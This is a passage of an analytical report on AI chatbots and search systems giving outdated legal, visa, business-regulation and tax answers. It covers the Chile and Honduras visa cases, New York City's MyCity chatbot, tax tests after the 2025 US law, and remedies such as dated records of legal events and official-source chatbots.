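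However, a system that passed a flag on from an overruled case to every case citing it would hide valid precedents. For example, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, it expressly left in place earlier decisions that had used *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions.

De Martim proposes a record of dated legal events. For case law, each entry could contain the later decision, the earlier one, the date and the point of law affected. A precedent *c* would then be good law on point *p* at date *d* if

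decided(*c*) ≤ *d*, and no event dated on or before *d* had ended *c*'s force on *p*.

For a question set in 2010, such a system would return *Roe* on viability but not on the rules for each trimester. A single flag for the whole case can't make this distinction. Each decision would have to be divided into points of law, but editors at legal publishers already do much of that work when they write a short summary, called a headnote, for each point.

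The record should also keep two dates for each event, the day it took legal effect and the day it entered the system. Suppose a court overrules a case on Monday and the database records this on Thursday. A lawyer who searches on Tuesday gets an outdated answer, and the two dates would show that the database did not yet include the overruling decision.

Some overrulings are harder to record because the court reaches a decision that is incompatible with an older precedent but never mentions that precedent. De Martim recommends that a system wait until a court recognises the change, or flag the question for a person, rather than silently infer that the precedent has been overruled. Citators already have a label for later recognition. In Demir and Canbaz's data, "overruling recognized by" appears 18 times and "overruled" appears six times.

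De Martim reports no experiment and writes mainly about legislation. Dated retrieval worked well for statutes partly because somebody had already recorded when each version began and ended. For case law, somebody first has to read the new opinion and decide what it overruled. The best models in Zhang and colleagues' test failed at this more than a quarter of the time, even when the court had explicitly stated what it was overruling.

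*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes a system that, for now, searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives instead of searching case law directly. Its developers decided that direct searches were too unreliable without information on which cases were still good law. The documents it searches include alerts about overturned cases. An old brief can still cite a case that a court has since overruled, so defenders depend on their colleagues to keep the alerts up to date.

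## Entry rules, taxes and business regulations in advice to the public

A traveller who asks a chatbot about visas may not learn of a mistake until the check-in desk, whereas a lawyer can look up a case in a citator before relying on it. Only a few of the published mistakes in advice to the public clearly came from outdated information. Two travellers ran into trouble because a chatbot gave an entry rule that had expired. New York City's business chatbot gave an old minimum wage, and at least two answers in a 2026 test of US tax questions missed a recent change. Other widely reported answers were incomplete, or there is no evidence that they were ever correct.

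### Visas for Chile and Honduras

Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, got stuck at a Chilean airport and missed a conference after ChatGPT answered that he didn't need a visa, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025). The answer had once been right. Australians used to pay a fee of US$117 on arrival in Santiago and needed no visa. The Embassy of Chile in Australia, in *Reciprocity Fee*, announced that the fee would end on 16 December 2019 and that Australians would need an electronic visa from 9 May 2020. (Executive Traveller's *Chile scraps entry fee for Aussies, but plans new e-visa* gives 16 May.) The rule has since changed again:

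| Date of travel | Rule for Australian tourists | "You don't need a visa" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 December 2019 | Fee at Santiago airport, no visa | Right |
| 16 December 2019 to May 2020 | No fee, no visa | Right |
| May 2020 to 16 September 2025 | Visa | Wrong |
| Since 17 September 2025 | No visa for stays under 90 days | Right |

When the OECD listed the incident in March 2025, the answer had been out of date for almost five years. A knowledge cutoff can't explain that, because even the ChatGPT of early 2023 was trained on text up to 2021. Older pages may have outweighed newer ones in the training data. The model may also not have reliably learned Chile's rule and guessed from those of other South American countries, few of which required a visa from Australians at the time. The dates show that the answer matched an expired rule, but not why the model gave it. A short undated note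 by ktibow, *Why do LLMs think Australians don't need visas to enter Chile?*, implies that other models made the same mistake but reports no test.

Chile dropped the visa requirement on 17 September 2025 with immediate effect, according to Australian Frequent Flyer's *Chile Removes Visa Requirement for Australians*. The Australian government's travel site, Smartraveller, still listed the visa at that point, and a model that had learned the rule of 2020 to 2025 would have been wrong too. That mistake does less harm, because a traveller with an unnecessary visa can still board, but it can still deter people from travelling. One reader of the article had avoided Antarctic cruises that start or end in Chile because of the visa. Pollard's question also no longer works as a test, because a model that never learned of the 2020 change would now pass.

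In August 2026, Australia's assistant foreign minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, used Pollard's case as a warning in DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), but did not mention that the visa requirement had ended eleven months earlier. The interviewer found the idea of visiting Chile without a visa "a little bit unbelievable", although Australians could by then do so. Thistlethwaite blamed such errors on misinformation on the internet, which confuses outdated information with false information. A web page from January 2020 that told Australians they needed no visa was accurate at the time.

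The second traveller, Ross, is a writer with a UK passport who was flying from Colombia to Honduras. In *I Trusted AI for Visa Advice and Was Denied Boarding*, he describes typing "Do I need a visa to travel to Honduras?" into Google on the morning of the flight. The answer from Gemini, Google's model, was that US, Canadian, UK and EU citizens could visit for up to 90 days without one. The airline refused to give him a boarding pass. Only a Honduran embassy could issue the visa he needed, so he couldn't get it at the airport and flew to Panama instead. He puts his loss at $457, after a hotel agreed to refund a non-refundable booking.

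Ross doesn't date the trip, but he stayed at a hotel that opened in February 2025. By then the visa requirement was at least six months old. The FCDO's *Honduras* (2024), the UK foreign office's travel advice, lists every update to the page. The update of 12 July 2024 said that British nationals needed a visa as of that day, and another five days later gave the start date as 15 August. Gemini's answer was therefore out of date for British travellers, and since it appeared in a Google search, newer pages were presumably available to it.

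This rule has also been reversed, and British citizens have again been able to visit Honduras without a visa since 31 October 2026, according to the UK government's *Entry requirements*. For both countries, the answer "no visa" was right, then wrong, then right again, so a system that discards old answers when a rule changes would also need to detect when the rule changes back.

In a better-known case, ChatGPT's answer was up to date. In August 2025, the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass appeared in tears in a video that had more than 6 million views. She had asked ChatGPT whether she and her partner needed a visa for Puerto Rico, and it answered no. The Olive Press' *Don’t trust ChatGPT* (2025) points out that this was true. However, Spanish citizens do need an electronic travel authorisation called an ESTA, which the answer apparently left out. The couple couldn't board, as Ata reports in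 *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*. A newer source would not necessarily have helped, because the question was only about a visa.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, found that some of its advice would lead them to break the law. The outlet's follow-up, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), lists several examples, and Allen (2024), in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, adds the minimum wage. The dates separate two of these answers from the rest:

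| Chatbot's answer in spring 2024 | Rule at the time | When the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage is $15 an hour | $16 | Until the end of 2023 |
| Shops can refuse cash | Shops must accept it, with some exceptions | Until November 2020 |
| Employers can take workers' tips | They can't | No date reported |
| Landlords can turn away tenants with housing vouchers | They can't, except in rare cases | No date reported |

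The clearest case is the chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, which was correct when the city launched the chatbot but became outdated within about three months, when the wage rose on 1 January 2024 (Fortune (2024)). In early April, Entrepreneur magazine asked the same question, and the chatbot still answered $15.

The answer about cash was out of date before the chatbot existed. It matches the legal position before the city's 2020 law, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* (2020) put into practice. But a model that had never learned about the law could give the same answer by assuming that the city had no special rule, so this is a weaker example of outdated guidance than the answer about the wage.

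Allen's report for Reuters links the chatbot's errors to the general tendency of such systems to make things up. That may be true of the answer about tips, but the $15 wage was a real figure that had gone out of date, which calls for a different fix. The city had promised information from more than 2,000 official web pages. If the chatbot was using an old copy of the wage page, the city only had to refresh it. If the model was answering from its training data instead of the page, a fresh copy might not have been enough. Neither the city nor Microsoft, whose AI service the chatbot used, explained the cause.

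None of these reports identifies a business that paid a fine or a worker who lost wages because of the chatbot. An employer who followed the wage answer would have underpaid someone working 40 hours a week by $40 a week. The minimum wage has been $17 since 1 January 2026, according to NYC Business' *Minimum Wage*, so an assistant that learned the correct $16 rate in 2024 would now be wrong too.

### US tax questions after the 2025 law

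In the United States, the One Big Beautiful Bill, signed in July 2025, changed many rules for tax returns filed in early 2026. In a survey cited by Quartz, 21% of Americans said they planned to use AI to help with their taxes that year.

Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test by the personal finance company NerdWallet, in which three testers put seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, for a total of 63 conversations. Three questions came from an official practice quiz for tax preparers, and the chatbots got nearly all of these right. The other four were open-ended questions from invented taxpayers, and the outdated answers seem to have come from these.

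In some conversations, a chatbot offered a tax credit for a new Tesla after the credit had ended. In others, it denied any deduction for $10,000 of overtime pay, although the new law had created one. Both answers fit the old rules. A standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000 might also have come from an earlier year, but Woock doesn't give the chatbot's figure, so it can't be matched to a year. Some chatbots also recommended filing in the wrong state, an error unrelated to the old rules.

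The taxpayers were fictional, so nobody lost money. Woock expects that tax software or an accountant would have caught most of the errors before filing. The electric car answer is more worrying for someone who hasn't bought the car yet, because the software will reject the credit months later, when it is too late to reconsider the purchase.

A model with information about the new overtime rule can still give a wrong answer. A tax expert quoted by CBS News warned that an official heading, "No tax on overtime", could lead a model to wrongly calculate no tax at all on overtime pay. In medicine, models similarly recognised that a guideline had changed but left out its conditions.

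NerdWallet gives no rate for outdated answers. Other tests give error rates, but these can't stand in for one:

- Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. The figure doesn't separate stale answers from other mistakes.
- In a Loyola University Chicago study, chatbots were wrong about two thirds of the time on how much of a home sale is exempt from capital gains tax (Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*). The main limits on that exemption date from 1997, so outdated law is an unlikely cause.
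- The New York Times gave four chatbots eight invented tax cases and the forms they needed. Their results were wrong by more than $2,000 on average, according to The Washington Times (2026). With the forms supplied, many of these errors were probably in the calculation.

The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) describes one run of the New York Times test in which Claude downloaded a missing form from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and got the refund right. Claude made many errors in other runs. Looking up the current form can keep a model from using an outdated figure, but the model still has to fill in the form correctly.

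### Remedies in public services

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, launched in May 2026. It uses only official text, drawing its answers from more than 80,000 pages of government guidance and linking to them. In the government's own tests, its accuracy was 90%. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, found lower accuracy in a small test of tax questions.

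None of the errors that LITRG describes appears to come from outdated information. The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise from giving a house to a sister, although such a gift can lead to a tax bill. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they didn't have to repay a winter heating payment, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total income, and the person might have had other income. Restricting a chatbot to current guidance probably reduces outdated answers, but it doesn't ensure that the model applies the guidance correctly.

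The IRS has used chatbots that can give only prewritten answers, according to Thomson Reuters. Such chatbots can't invent rules, but their answers go out of date unless somebody rewrites them. Cohn warns in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (2026) that the chatbots' incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. The agency may not know how often this happens. Bramwell reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (2026) that a US Treasury inspector found the agency's data on the chatbots' performance unreliable.

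Companies can also limit what the model does. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, uses AI to guide people through the software but doesn't yet consider language models able to process taxes, according to Entrepreneur.

Update dates help readers judge how current an official page is. The FCDO's list for Honduras shows when the visa rule appeared and that its start date changed within a week. But readers can't tell from a date whether the publisher has missed a change, and a recently updated page can still contain an outdated sentence. Travellers about to fly may find it more practical to check Timatic, a database of entry rules that airlines use. It already had Chile's new rule when Smartraveller didn't.

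Many services simply refer people to other sources. In July 2026, Smartraveller warned that AI answers might be out of date and advised travellers to check visas and local laws against official sources. In the Australian government's research on young travellers, 82% said they expected to check what AI gave them, but people are less likely to check an answer they have no reason to doubt. Ross normally used the UK government's site but skipped it once, and he found the right answer there when he opened it at the airport.

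After The Markup's first report, New York City added a similar warning to its chatbot's page, describing the chatbot as a beta product and advising users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept.

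The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot didn't answer 23 of 48 user questions it should have been able to answer, including one about who the current mayor was. The auditors also got different answers when they repeated a question or wrote "nyc" instead of "NYC".

The city claimed that its chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 by dividing by all the questions users had asked, not only the prompts the city counted. Neither figure shows how many answers were outdated. A chatbot with 95% accuracy could still give the old minimum wage to every employer who asked, if few users asked about wages.

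The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026 and was directing visitors to its ordinary website, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He presented the closure as a way to save money rather than as a response to outdated answers in particular.
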